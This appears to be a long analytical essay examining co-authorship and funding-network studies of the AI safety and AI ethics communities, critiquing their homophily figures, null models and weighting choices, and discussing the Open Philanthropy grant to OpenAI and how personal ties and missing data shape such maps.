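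The researchers collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language processing, and three specialised in ethics or in secure and trustworthy AI. They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on hand-labelled papers, the keywords matched most of the relevant ones, but the false positive rate was 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. They therefore used a language model to screen titles and abstracts and remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed closely with the model and with each other.

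A paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that are for safety terms. A paper with a score of 1 is labelled "pure safety", one with a score of 0 is "pure ethics", and anything in between is "mixed". Authors are labelled the same way, using all their papers together. The collection has nearly equal numbers of safety papers (2,874) and ethics papers (2,959), plus 609 mixed ones.

The keyword lists are broad. "Distributional shift", the problem of a model meeting data unlike its training data, is a safety keyword, while "hate speech" and "copyright" are ethics keywords. Because the labels are based on vocabulary, which is only loosely related to community membership, somebody who makes image classifiers more robust can count as a pure safety author without any connection to the organisations on the critics' maps.

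### What 83 percent measures

Roytburg and Miller limited their author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection. Of these, 27 percent are pure safety, 22 percent are pure ethics and 51 percent are mixed. Only about 9 percent of authors with one paper are mixed, because they take the label of that paper. So some of the apparent specialisation in the full list of authors is due to short publication records.

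If authors picked their papers at random from the whole collection, about 59 percent of those with two papers would be mixed, and the share would be higher for those with more. The real figure is lower, so authors specialise to some extent. But half of the repeat authors have used both vocabularies, which is a lot for two communities that supposedly have little to do with each other. An author counts as mixed even with nine safety papers and one ethics paper, or with a single ethics keyword in their safety papers, so we can't conclude that half of the repeat authors belong to both camps.

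The study's main result is a homophily of 83.1 percent, the share of ties that join authors of the same kind. Roytburg and Miller describe these as ties between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but that can't be literally true. Every paper in the collection contains at least one safety or ethics keyword. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, a safety keyword would make the ethics author mixed, and an ethics keyword would make the safety author mixed. Two pure authors from opposite sides can therefore never share a paper, and homophily among pure authors would be 100 percent regardless of who collaborated. The calculation must have put at least some mixed authors on one side or the other, but the paper does not explain how.

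The paper also gives a figure for each group: 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. It looks like a mistake that both are lower than the overall figure, but the reason is that ties between the groups count against each of them. Suppose there are 100 such ties. A homophily of 73.5 percent then requires 277 ties within safety, and 68.2 percent requires 214 within ethics. Each group's figure includes all 100 cross ties in the denominator, while the overall figure includes them only once:

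(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 0.831.

This matches the published figure exactly, which confirms that the calculation had two groups and no third one for mixed authors.

The same numbers imply that safety authors have about 55 percent of all tie ends. If ties formed at random, about 51 percent would fall within a group, so the 83 percent figure should be compared with 51 percent. Even this comparison overstates the divide, because a joint paper counts towards the labels of both co-authors. In a simple model, every author writes three papers, a coin flip decides whether each is about safety or ethics, and authors take the label of the majority. Two people with one joint paper would then have the same label 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the labels were shuffled, although nobody prefers one kind of colleague to another.

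Comparing the figure with that for another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics, would also help. Specialists mostly write with other specialists, so 83 percent may be ordinary.

### Reading the bridges against two null models

Roytburg and Miller tested their results against two null models, label shuffling and degree-preserving rewiring, with 1,000 random versions of each. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels while keeping every tie in place shows what to expect if a person's field made no difference to whom they publish with. Rewiring usually means picking two ties, say A–B and C–D, replacing them with A–D and C–B, and repeating this many times. Everyone keeps the same number of co-authors, so the rewired networks show how much of the result follows from some people having many co-authors and others few.

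The bridge test measures how many of the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors run through a small group of top authors. It then removes the best-connected authors and measures again.

| Share of safety–ethics paths through top authors | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1%, nobody removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5%, nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
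| Top 5%, 100 authors removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, 200 authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

About 46 people, the top 1 percent, are the ones on whom 58 percent of the paths between safety and ethics depend. Their large number of co-authors would by itself account for 38.3 percent. The shape of the network adds 14.6 points, and the division into safety and ethics adds only 5.1. These people would therefore be almost as important between two random sets of authors in the same network.

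This kind of concentration is common in science. Newman, in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, mapped co-authorship in physics, biomedicine and computer science in the late 1990s and called the effect "funneling". In the physics data, on average, 64 percent of a scientist's shortest paths to everyone else ran through one collaborator, and another 17 percent ran through a second.

The rewired network is also a weak baseline. A paper with ten authors creates 45 ties among them, and rewiring scatters those ties across the whole field, which breaks up the research teams. A fairer null model would shuffle authors between papers while keeping the number of authors on each paper the same, as the study of Fortune 1000 boards did with directors.

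Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields extremely fragile, and write that the loss of connectivity "far outpaces the decay in our null models". But their table shows a smaller loss in the real network than in either null model. After the removal of 200 authors, the share of paths through the top 5 percent had fallen by 42 percent of its starting value in the real network, compared with 45 percent with shuffled labels and 76 percent with rewired ties.

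A fall in this measure is not clearly bad, since the paths may now just run through other authors. A better test of fragility would count how many safety–ethics pairs are still connected by some path after the removals.

In the table, the top 1 percent of authors carry no paths once 100 authors are removed. The same happens in both null models, presumably because the top 1 percent were among the 100. Some paths must have remained, because the top 5 percent still carried 81.8 percent of them, but bradleclerc's *Closing the Gap* describes the result as a drop to zero in connectivity between the two communities. The paper's abstract attributes over 85 percent of the bridging to 5 percent of papers, but the table's figures are for authors.

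The last test is about reach, the share of pairs who can get to each other within a given number of steps. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. The appendix breaks this down:

| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
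| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a random safety author than another ethics author. Pairs within a group are more likely on average to be connected than pairs across groups, but only because safety authors are well connected to one another. At seven steps, this difference is no longer significant. Much of the pattern could therefore come from ethics research being scattered, perhaps because it draws on so many disciplines. Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field*, a project to map the co-authors, institutions and citations of that field alone, may help settle this.

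The 21.5 percent benchmark is probably also too high. If only pure authors had been shuffled, it would be about 18.6 percent, the average of the three five-step figures weighted by the number of pure authors on each side. The higher figure suggests that the shuffle also included mixed authors and that they are better connected than the rest. Against 18.6 percent, the shortfall for safety–ethics pairs would be closer to 2 points than to 5.

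There seems to be a divide, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The two camps also seem less divided in what they write about. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers up to July 2025. It sorted papers by source rather than by keyword. The ethics papers are the proceedings of two ethics conferences, and the safety papers come from an earlier survey and from the publications of selected labs and researchers.

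Some topics appear almost entirely in one field, such as environmental inequity in ethics and self-improving AI in safety. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but often for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers want explanations that people can use to challenge a decision, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the model. The two fields' papers have also grown more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

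They describe four ways the camps can deal with their differences: attack each other, ignore each other, share venues while talking past each other, or work on common problems. The first three would mostly leave the same gap on a co-authorship map, so a gap doesn't show whether the camps are hostile or indifferent to each other.

### A map of 200 hand-picked papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, by two PhD students, tries to map the AI safety canon, meaning the papers that people in the field regard as important, and mostly leaves out the ethics literature. The students started from landmark papers published between 2015 and 2025 and found more through X, two online forums where safety researchers post, and Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers. They then checked their list against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references of a textbook. The final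 list had 200 papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

Over 95 percent of the authors belong to one component, as do 95.6 percent of the institutions. University and company authors form distinct clusters within it. Elite universities have the highest eigenvector centrality. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but rank much lower on this measure, so the students call the labs insular. They compare AI safety to a "trading zone", where institutions of different kinds exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while remaining autonomous.

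A giant component of 95 percent is large but not unheard of. Newman found 92.6 percent in biomedicine and 57.2 percent in computer science, though the computer science figure came from a database with many gaps. In *The structure of segregation in co-authorship networks*, Jaramillo, Williams and colleagues (2022) used a much fuller collection of computer science papers but looked at single years. *Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines* (2025) covers two security conferences, SOUPS and FC. The lowest figure comes from *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020), which covers general AI research and leaves out uncited work.

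| Network | Period | Authors in the largest component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety canon | 2015–2025 | over 95% |
| Biomedicine (Newman) | 1995–1999 | 92.6% |
| Physics preprints (Newman) | 1995–1999 | 85.4% |
| Computer science (Newman) | 1995–1999 | 57.2% |
| Computer science (Jaramillo and colleagues) | 2010 | 54% |
| SOUPS security conference | all years studied | 51.7% |
| FC security conference | all years studied | 42.0% |
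| AI in general | 1998–2017 | about 6% |

The students' map is not enough to show that AI safety is the most tightly knit of these fields. Jaramillo and colleagues point out that the component grows with the length of the period, and the students' map covers eleven years. The way the students found papers matters even more. If an analyst looks up a prominent researcher who is already on the map and adds another of that person's papers, all its authors automatically join the component. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly because they thought they could only find the relevant ones by following links between authors, which would have distorted the result in this way.

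The students also found that a small group of people with several affiliations connects much of the network. Less than 10 percent of authors have more than one affiliation across their papers, but they make up over 60 percent of the top quarter by betweenness. Most of them changed employer in mid-career. The finding is plausible, but part of it follows from how betweenness and affiliation are measured. An author with only one paper has a betweenness of zero, because that paper already ties all their co-authors to each other and no shortest path needs to pass through the author. An author also needs at least two papers to show a change of affiliation. The relevant comparison is therefore between people who moved and people who stayed but have as many papers.

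### Assortativity and insular labs

The post also reports an assortativity of 0.087, apparently by type of institution. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defined this coefficient to correct homophily for chance:

r = (share of ties within a type − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance).

The expected share is the sum of the squares of each type's share of tie ends. A value of 1 means all ties are within a type, 0 means random mixing, and a negative value means ties between types are more common than expected by chance. Newman calculated 0.621 for the race of sexual partners in a San Francisco study and 0.586 for American college football teams, which mostly play others in their own conference. If there were two types of institution with equal numbers of tie ends, 0.087 would mean about 54 percent of ties were within a type instead of the expected 50. Universities,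 companies and nonprofits therefore collaborate across types almost as much as expected by chance.

The labs can be insular while the network as a whole mixes freely, probably because an institution has no ties to itself. A paper by forty people at one lab adds to the lab's output but creates no tie on the map of institutions, so it raises neither the lab's centrality nor the number of ties between institutions of the same type. A large lab can also staff a project from its own offices, while a university group of five often needs outside partners. To show that the labs are unusually closed, the students would have to compare them with other employers of similar size. The labs' low centrality also doesn't show how much company money influences academic research.

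Applying the same formula to the homophily figures from the conference papers gives an assortativity of about 0.66 between safety and ethics. Researchers appear to sort themselves by subject far more than by type of employer. The real difference is probably smaller than the gap between 0.66 and 0.087, because shared papers inflate the first figure and the missing internal ties lower the second.

### How much a large paper should count

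A paper with many authors creates many ties, so analysts usually give each tie less weight. The students used 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors, and called it Newman's weighting. But Newman used 1/(n − 1), without the square root, as did later studies such as the one by Jaramillo and colleagues. Newman's formula assumes that a scientist divides their time equally among their n − 1 co-authors on a paper. Each person's ties from one paper then add up to 1, and their ties from all papers add up to the number of papers they have written with others.

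With the square root, each person's ties from one paper add up to √(n − 1), which grows with the length of the author list. The difference is large for a paper with 101 authors, who form 5,050 pairs:

| Rule | Weight of each tie | Total per author | Total for the paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/(n − 1) | 0.01 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 1/√(n − 1) | 0.1 | 10 | 505 |
| No weighting | 1 | 100 | 5,050 |

A paper with two authors has a total weight of 1 under all three rules. The students chose their rule so that large papers would not overwhelm the network, but it still gives a paper with 101 authors ten times the weight it has under Newman's rule. Under the students' rule, someone who wrote only that paper has ties as strong in total as someone who wrote ten two-author papers, each with a different partner.

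*Scientific success from the perspective of the strength of weak ties* (2021) criticizes Newman's rule for ignoring the synergy of group work and scientists' tendency to stay with earlier partners, and favors counting joint papers instead. One could defend the square root as a compromise between the two. The choice of rule doesn't affect the 95 percent, because a component depends only on which ties exist. It does affect any measure that uses tie strength, and it should matter most for labs whose papers have very long author lists.

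### Objections from readers

The students posted their map to ask whether the list of papers was right, and several readers thought it was too short. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, had alone contributed to about 185 papers. Adding the publications of similar programmes would bring the list to perhaps 400 or 500. Another reader suggested lowering the bar for quality and including much more work, to see whether the results changed. The students agreed this would be an important check and said they planned to do it eventually. They had considered selecting papers by keyword but feared this would distort the picture of such a fragmented field, which was reasonable given the trouble keywords caused in the conference study.

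The comment about fellowships also raises a problem with the finding that universities are central. Suppose a doctoral student joins a fellowship, gets a mentor from a lab and publishes a paper with that mentor. If the student gives only the university as an affiliation, the map will show a tie between the university and the lab but leave out the fellowship that created it. The students accepted that the centrality of universities might be an artefact of such cases. They promised to check how common they were and how many authors with several affiliations were mentors or fellows.

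A third reader objected that the list reflects what a particular circle treats as canon, and recommended studying citations as well. About 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, and they would form a much larger and different population. The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects someone's opinions, and asked for names that would balance theirs. They had decided against citations because old papers are hard to compare with new ones and people also cite work they disagree with. They were more interested in collaboration than influence, and a joint paper is easier to interpret than a citation.

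Readers also wanted to see the same map for research that makes AI more capable. The students had been considering a comparison with an outside field, such as blockchain market design, to find out whether AI safety's position between universities and companies is special or typical. Until they have a comparison, the trading zone is hard to interpret. They announced a follow-up with revised maps once they had collected a month of feedback.

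### Why one map splits and the other holds together

The results of the two studies are compatible, because a network can have very high homophily and still form a single component. Suppose there are two groups of 50 people, everyone has written with everyone else in their own group, and one joint paper links a member of each. All but one of the 2,451 ties are within a group, yet everybody can reach everybody. A giant component requires only that at least one path connect any two of its members, however few ties cross between the groups the analyst has defined to measure homophily.

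The studies also selected people differently. Roytburg and Miller's keywords picked up thousands of authors who work on robustness or explainability and may never have heard of one another. Even among safety authors, only 40 percent of pairs are connected within seven steps. The students started with people whom insiders consider important, who are more likely to have worked together. Their map could hardly show a split between safety and ethics, because it leaves out most of the ethics literature.

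Neither map is a good test of the critics' claims about AI safety. The conference study covers a much wider population than the organisations the critics have in mind, the students' list is a selection of the field's best-known work, and neither includes funders.

### What joint papers say about outlook

Of the four claims about a tie, a joint paper best supports contact, especially when the author list is short. Newman thought that most co-authors know each other but doubted that this holds for all 499,500 pairs on a physics paper with 1,000 authors. A missing tie is much weaker evidence of a lack of contact. Pepe (2011), in *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship in scientific collaboration networks*, asked the members of a research centre in California whom they had met in person and would greet if they ran into them. About half replied. Their answers produced 4,805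 ties, compared with 1,747 from joint papers, so at least 3,058 pairs knew each other without having published together. A similar survey of safety and ethics researchers might find a good deal of contact between the two groups.

Writing a joint paper takes some coordination because the co-authors have to agree on the text, but they need not agree on anything else. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting about openness and safety in AI. Its 20 authors came from 15 organisations, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of large technology companies. On a co-authorship map, the paper creates 190 ties and links AI Now directly to Meta and Google DeepMind. The authors presumably agree that openness matters for safety, but the paper doesn't show that they hold the same views on regulating Meta.

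Distance on the map is also a poor measure of disagreement. Newman traced the shortest paths between Duncan Watts and Laszlo Barabási, two network scientists who knew each other and each other's work well. They had not written a paper together, and the paths between them ran partly through papers in other fields. Newman took this as a good sign, because people from different scientific camps are more likely to have independent opinions. On that reasoning, a field whose members all come from one group deserves more suspicion than a field with long paths between its members, but an analyst would still have to read their work to see whether they disagree.

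Ethnographers have tried to observe a shared outlook more directly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, who followed the forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions of the AI safety community around effective altruism. They described close-knit networks, a common jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk of intellectual monoculture. These findings are more relevant to the critics' charge than any author list, although people also need a common jargon to argue with each other. The findings apply to a much smaller group than the one in the conference data, and most of the 9,634 people whom Roytburg and Miller label as pure safety authors have probably never posted on one of those forums.

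## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI: personal ties and where to draw the boundary

Co-authorship is easy to map because papers list their authors, but friendships, marriages and shared houses rarely leave a public record. For its 2017 grant to OpenAI, however, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published the personal ties itself.

Open Philanthropy (2017) promised OpenAI, then a nonprofit a little over a year old, $30 million in general support, $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal, expecting most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI rather than from the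 money.

The page has a short section of disclosures near the end. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The adviser roles may matter more than the shared house. Open Philanthropy wanted to work with a leading AI developer, and it identified OpenAI and DeepMind largely based on the views of its technical advisers. It did not say which advisers. If Amodei and Christiano were among them, Open Philanthropy was partly relying on OpenAI's employees to judge OpenAI.

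The grant provides a lot of evidence for the four claims. The shared house establishes contact. Open Philanthropy also announced a plan for Karnofsky to help oversee OpenAI's safety work, which is coordination. It showed a shared outlook by calling OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us", though it had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI widely and thought new disagreements were possible. The evidence of dependence is weaker. OpenAI had other significant sources of revenue, and Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its own share of the budget, though it admitted this was less true of its other grantees in the field. The personal ties are evidence only of contact, and the rest of the evidence comes from what Open Philanthropy wrote about its plans and opinions.

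Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, two years before the board briefly removed chief executive Sam Altman. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy.

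Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), founded the Alignment Research Center, and headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which helps oversee the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. The other three now work at Anthropic, whose main competitor is OpenAI.

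### One grant in several records

Without the disclosure, an analyst could have learned very little about these personal ties from a grants database. In August 2017, a user called riceissa (2017) compiled a list of 202 Open Philanthropy grants. The row for the OpenAI grant contains the grantee's name, the amount, the date, the label "AI risk" and a mark for whether the funder had disclosed a relationship, but it doesn't name any people.

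| Record | What an analyst would find | What an analyst would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grants database | $30 million to OpenAI in March 2017 | Everyone involved |
| List of OpenAI's directors | Karnofsky's seat | The money, the advisers, the house and the engagement |
| Co-authorship map | A joint paper by Dario Amodei and Christiano | The money, Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei |
| Disclosure | The adviser roles, the house and the engagement | Whether any of them affected the decision |

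*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the joint paper from 2016, lists the two men's affiliations as Google and the University of California, Berkeley, so it would not have shown that either of them worked at OpenAI. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, published a second public record of the grant, a notice that includes both the money and the board seat.

The analyst still has to decide how to code the disclosure. In another set of tables, riceissa listed the people on the funder's side of each disclosed relationship, and put Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano there for the OpenAI grant. But Amodei and Christiano worked for OpenAI, so they could equally go on the grantee's side. A two-mode network of funders and grantees has no good place for someone who belongs to both groups.

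Assigning grants to individuals can also lead to counting the same grant more than once. riceissa's first table credited Karnofsky with about $96 million in grants with disclosed relationships because it listed the OpenAI grant three times. Without the duplicates, the total was $33 million.

riceissa made these tables just in time. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the funder generally stopped publishing disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones from its website, because some of them seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It left a few in place where people had already discussed the relationship in public, or where a reader needed it to understand the basic case for the grant.

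The funder still collected the information. According to a 2025 summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, Open Philanthropy required every grant investigator to keep a list of relationships that might overlap with their work, including family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update it at least once a year. Its private files may well be the best record of personal ties in AI safety. Open Philanthropy's lawyers decided how to handle each serious conflict. Sometimes it was enough to tell the people approving the grant. In other cases an independent reviewer had to assess it, or the investigator had to withdraw.

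### Who belongs on the map

An analyst who knows about the engagement still has to decide whether to include Daniela Amodei, who worked for neither organisation in March 2017 and joined OpenAI later. The sociologists Edward Laumann, Peter Marsden and David Prensky wrote the classic account of this boundary specification problem in 1983. *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* (Small, Perry and colleagues, 2021) summarises their argument that network data are valid only if the boundary fits the social system under study. If so, there is no single correct list of who belongs to AI safety. Daniela Amodei should be included in a study of who could have influenced the 2017 grant, but not in a study of who was publishing safety research that year.

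Laumann and his co-authors distinguished two ways of drawing a network's boundary. Kossinets (2008) explains in *Effects of missing data in social networks* that a realist lets the participants decide, so the group exists insofar as it is "consciously experienced as such by the actors composing it". A nominalist sets a rule that suits the research question, whether or not the people included would see themselves as a group.

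The map of organisations on AISafety.com is close to a realist boundary. People in the field maintain it, sort the entries into 16 categories and take suggestions from users. When they launched a redesigned version, a reader asked whether they had deliberately left out Tarbell, which funds journalism about AI. They had not, and they added it. The map also has a "graveyard" for discontinued projects, which an analyst would need in order to study why some organisations survive.

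However, the directory exists to help people find organisations, and an entry doesn't show that the organisation feels part of a community. Participants can also disagree about the boundary. The Center for AI Safety recently signed a statement that Anthropic is not a safe AI company, so the two might give different answers if asked who belongs to the field. Kossinets repeats Laumann's advice to check, rather than assume, that an analyst's boundary matches the participants' sense of it.

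Stanford University's *AI Civil Society Database* comes closer to the nominalist approach. Bernholz and Blake looked for organisations that claim to develop or research tools to make AI "safe", "responsible", "trustworthy" or "ethical", and did most of the work between July and November 2023. This rule puts AI safety and AI ethics on one list, although many people in both camps would object. Unlike most critics' maps, the database has a "Decision Rules" column, which records how they handled difficult cases such as websites in other languages, China and Russia, and effective altruism.

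The database was meant to test two hypotheses that roughly match the critics' charge. The first was that a small group of people with strong connections stood behind hundreds of new organisations. The second was that unusually many of these organisations were "hybrids", which had different names and legal forms but the same founders, funders or employees.

Testing this would take some care. Bernholz and Blake found organisations partly through funders' websites, which list grantees of the same funder together, so their sample would contain a good deal of shared funding even if the field as a whole had little. They would also need a comparison, because new fields are often started by a few enthusiasts, and early climate or biosecurity groups might have just as many founders in common.

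Whichever approach analysts take, they need a way to pick the nodes. Marin and Wellman (2009), in *Social Network Analysis*, describe three methods from Laumann's work, using heart disease researchers as the example. Selection by position includes everyone who holds a certain kind of post, such as a job in a hospital cardiology department. Selection by event includes everyone who took part in certain events, such as at least two cardiology conferences in three years. Selection by relation starts with a few people, adds everyone tied to them, and continues outwards.

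For AI safety in 2017, a position rule might cover the staff and directors of the main funders and labs. It would include Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Christiano but leave out Daniela Amodei. An event rule might use the guest list of a safety conference or the signatures on an open letter. Kossinets warns that people who go to events may be more gregarious than those who stay away, and the rule would miss any funder who never attended one. A relation rule that started from Karnofsky and counted personal ties would include all four people at the first step. Marin and Wellman note that researchers often combine the methods, for example by requiring both a job in the field and attendance at its conferences.

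### What happens when nodes and ties are missing

Kossinets uses a small example to show how much an omission can matter. Seven people, A to G, belong to three groups, which could be shared houses or joint projects. A, B and C are in the first group, C, D and E in the second, and D, E, F and G in the third. Two people have a tie if they share a group. An analyst might overlook D, or might find all seven people but miss the group that contains C, D and E.

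| Measure | Complete network | D missing | Group C–D–E missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ties | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Average ties per person | 3.14 | 2.33 | 2.57 |
| Density | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Separate components | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Betweenness of C | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Betweenness of E | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |

Without D, the average number of ties falls by about a quarter, and E's betweenness triples because E now appears to be the only route from the others to F and G. In the full network, D connects them too. If the analyst misses the group instead, the network splits in two and nobody is a broker. Kossinets cites Malcolm Sparrow, who studied criminal networks and thought that fuzzy boundaries made density "almost meaningless" and that betweenness was probably the most useful measure. In this example, however, betweenness is much more fragile than density.

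Missing ties also tend to come in groups. The 2017 disclosure names three residents of one house, which makes three ties, one between each pair. An analyst who didn't know about the house would have missed all three.

Kossinets also tested larger networks, starting with 16,726 physicists and their 22,016 papers. Kossinets deleted authors or papers at random and measured when the results became wrong by more than 10 percent. The size of the largest component was off by that much once about 8 percent of the authors or about 15 percent of the papers were missing. Missing data can also make a field look more tightly clustered than it is. With about a quarter of the papers missing, the network looked 10 percent more clustered because the remaining groups had lost their connections to one another.

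These deletions were random, but the gaps in a real map usually aren't, because funders leave some grants out deliberately. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* commits the funder to publishing the "vast majority" of its grants, with rare exceptions when publication could endanger grantees, intrude on their privacy or make their work much less effective. Some entries combine several similar grants. Open Philanthropy's *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* says that the funder sometimes wrote very little about a grant because the grantee was uncomfortable with what it would have shared. If the missing grants are the politically sensitive ones, a map of policy groups will have bigger gaps than a map of technical research, and Kossinets's percentages won't apply to either.

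### Starting from the suspected centre

Selection by relation, also known as snowball sampling, is the natural method for a critic who already suspects someone. Kossinets describes how police investigators use it, starting with a few main suspects and adding their contacts, then the contacts' contacts. This works well for finding accomplices but badly for finding out who is at the centre of a network, because the starting point will nearly always look central.

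In a large hypothetical field, every organisation has exactly four partners and none is more important than any other. An organisation's partners have no ties to one another, and no two of them share another partner. An analyst who suspects organisation X looks up its four partners, then the three other partners of each, and stops. The map has 17 nodes. X has a betweenness of 0.8 on this map, because 96 of the 120 pairs of other nodes can reach each other only through X. The four partners score 0.35 each, and the twelve organisations at the edge score 0, though each has three more partners that the analyst never looked up. If the analyst had started from one of those twelve, that organisation would have scored 0.8 and X would have been at the edge.

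Degree is a little less misleading here, because X and its partners each have four ties. But in practice, analysts tend to research their suspect more thoroughly than they research anyone else, which distorts degree too.

An analyst who mapped the network outward from Karnofsky in 2017 would have found Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, the Amodeis and Christiano straight away. The next step would have added other grantees, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Open Philanthropy hoped to connect more closely with OpenAI. Karnofsky did hold an influential position, but the evidence for this is his control over grants and his seat on OpenAI's board. He would have scored highly on the map even without them, because the map started from him. The analyst could test for this by redrawing the map from several other starting points, including people nobody suspects, and checking who still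 scores highest.

### Open groups look more entangled

People also differ in how willing they are to reveal their ties. *Missing data in multiplex networks* (2014) suggests that teenagers might be more willing than adults to talk about their relationships, so a survey would find more ties among teenagers than among equally sociable adults. Organisations differ in the same way. If two groups of 20 people each have 40 friendships, but one group publishes half of them and the other publishes one in twenty, an analyst would calculate densities of about 0.11 and 0.01 for two equally close-knit groups.

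riceissa's list gives an idea of how often Open Philanthropy disclosed relationships before it changed its policy. It had done so for 6 of its 11 grants on AI risk, or 55 percent, but for only 20 of its 191 other grants, or 10 percent. If the 26 disclosures had fallen on grants at random, six or more would have landed on the AI grants less than once in a thousand tries.

Since one funder made all these grants, the gap probably reflects more than a difference in openness. AI safety was a tiny field in 2017, so the staff very likely knew many of the grantees. But different employees handled different causes and may have had different ideas of what to disclose, and a grant without a disclosure could have involved a friend. The figures aren't evidence that Open Philanthropy was more entangled with its grantees than other foundations were. Most foundations publish nothing comparable, so their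 friendships would be missing from any network map.

A fair comparison between safety groups and their opponents should therefore use ties that both sides have to disclose, such as the directors and grants listed in tax filings. Including housemates for one side just because that side disclosed them would penalise it for its candour and give other organisations a reason to disclose less.

### The case for and against recording personal ties

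The best argument for counting personal ties is that funders take them seriously. Open Philanthropy's conflict policy gives the example of an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, and some conflicts lead the employee to withdraw from the decision. On its page about the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy listed the existing "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage because they would help communication. A critic could reasonably ask whether those relationships also made the funder less sceptical.

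Personal ties may influence people even when they have no formal tie, as Shue's study of Harvard classmates found for executives' pay and acquisitions. Leaving the shared house and the engagement off the map would make it look as if Open Philanthropy had sent money and a director to relative strangers.

Sharing a house is weak evidence of what people think. Christiano lived with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei in 2017 and now sits on the board of a company that competes with theirs. That weakens the case for treating the old household as a lasting bloc, though a critic could reply that the same few people keep turning up in positions of oversight. Ties also change, so a network map is misleading if it shows a 2017 housemate and a 2026 employer as equal lines without dates.

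The ties do not show that the decision would have been different without them. Open Philanthropy gave reasons for the grant that someone without those ties could also have found convincing, such as OpenAI's likely importance if powerful AI came soon. Influence is hard to demonstrate even for the formal tie, the board seat. A commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* noted that it is generally hard to establish what a board would have done without a particular member.

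Mapping personal ties also raises privacy concerns. A foundation's director accepts some scrutiny with the job, but a partner or housemate may have accepted none. Once a relationship is public, the people involved can't control how others interpret it. Huxiu's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "The Great Gatsby", traces ties from Karnofsky's friends, housemates and donors to Anthropic, and compares their circle with racist occultists in early twentieth-century Vienna. The shared house and the marriage are real, but they don't support that comparison.

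Personal ties are probably more useful for examining a particular decision than for mapping a field, because nobody outside the organisations could collect them evenly enough to calculate a meaningful density or centrality. Repeating the OpenAI disclosure is easier to justify than reprinting the ones Open Philanthropy withdrew. Karnofsky ran the organisation that made the OpenAI grant, the ties were directly relevant to it, and the funder has left the disclosure on its website. All four people have since taken prominent jobs. The withdrawn disclosures, which survive in copies like riceissa's, name many people with less power over less money. An analyst who needs to mention a tie can often leave out the name, since "an adviser to the funder lived with its director" is enough to show the conflict.

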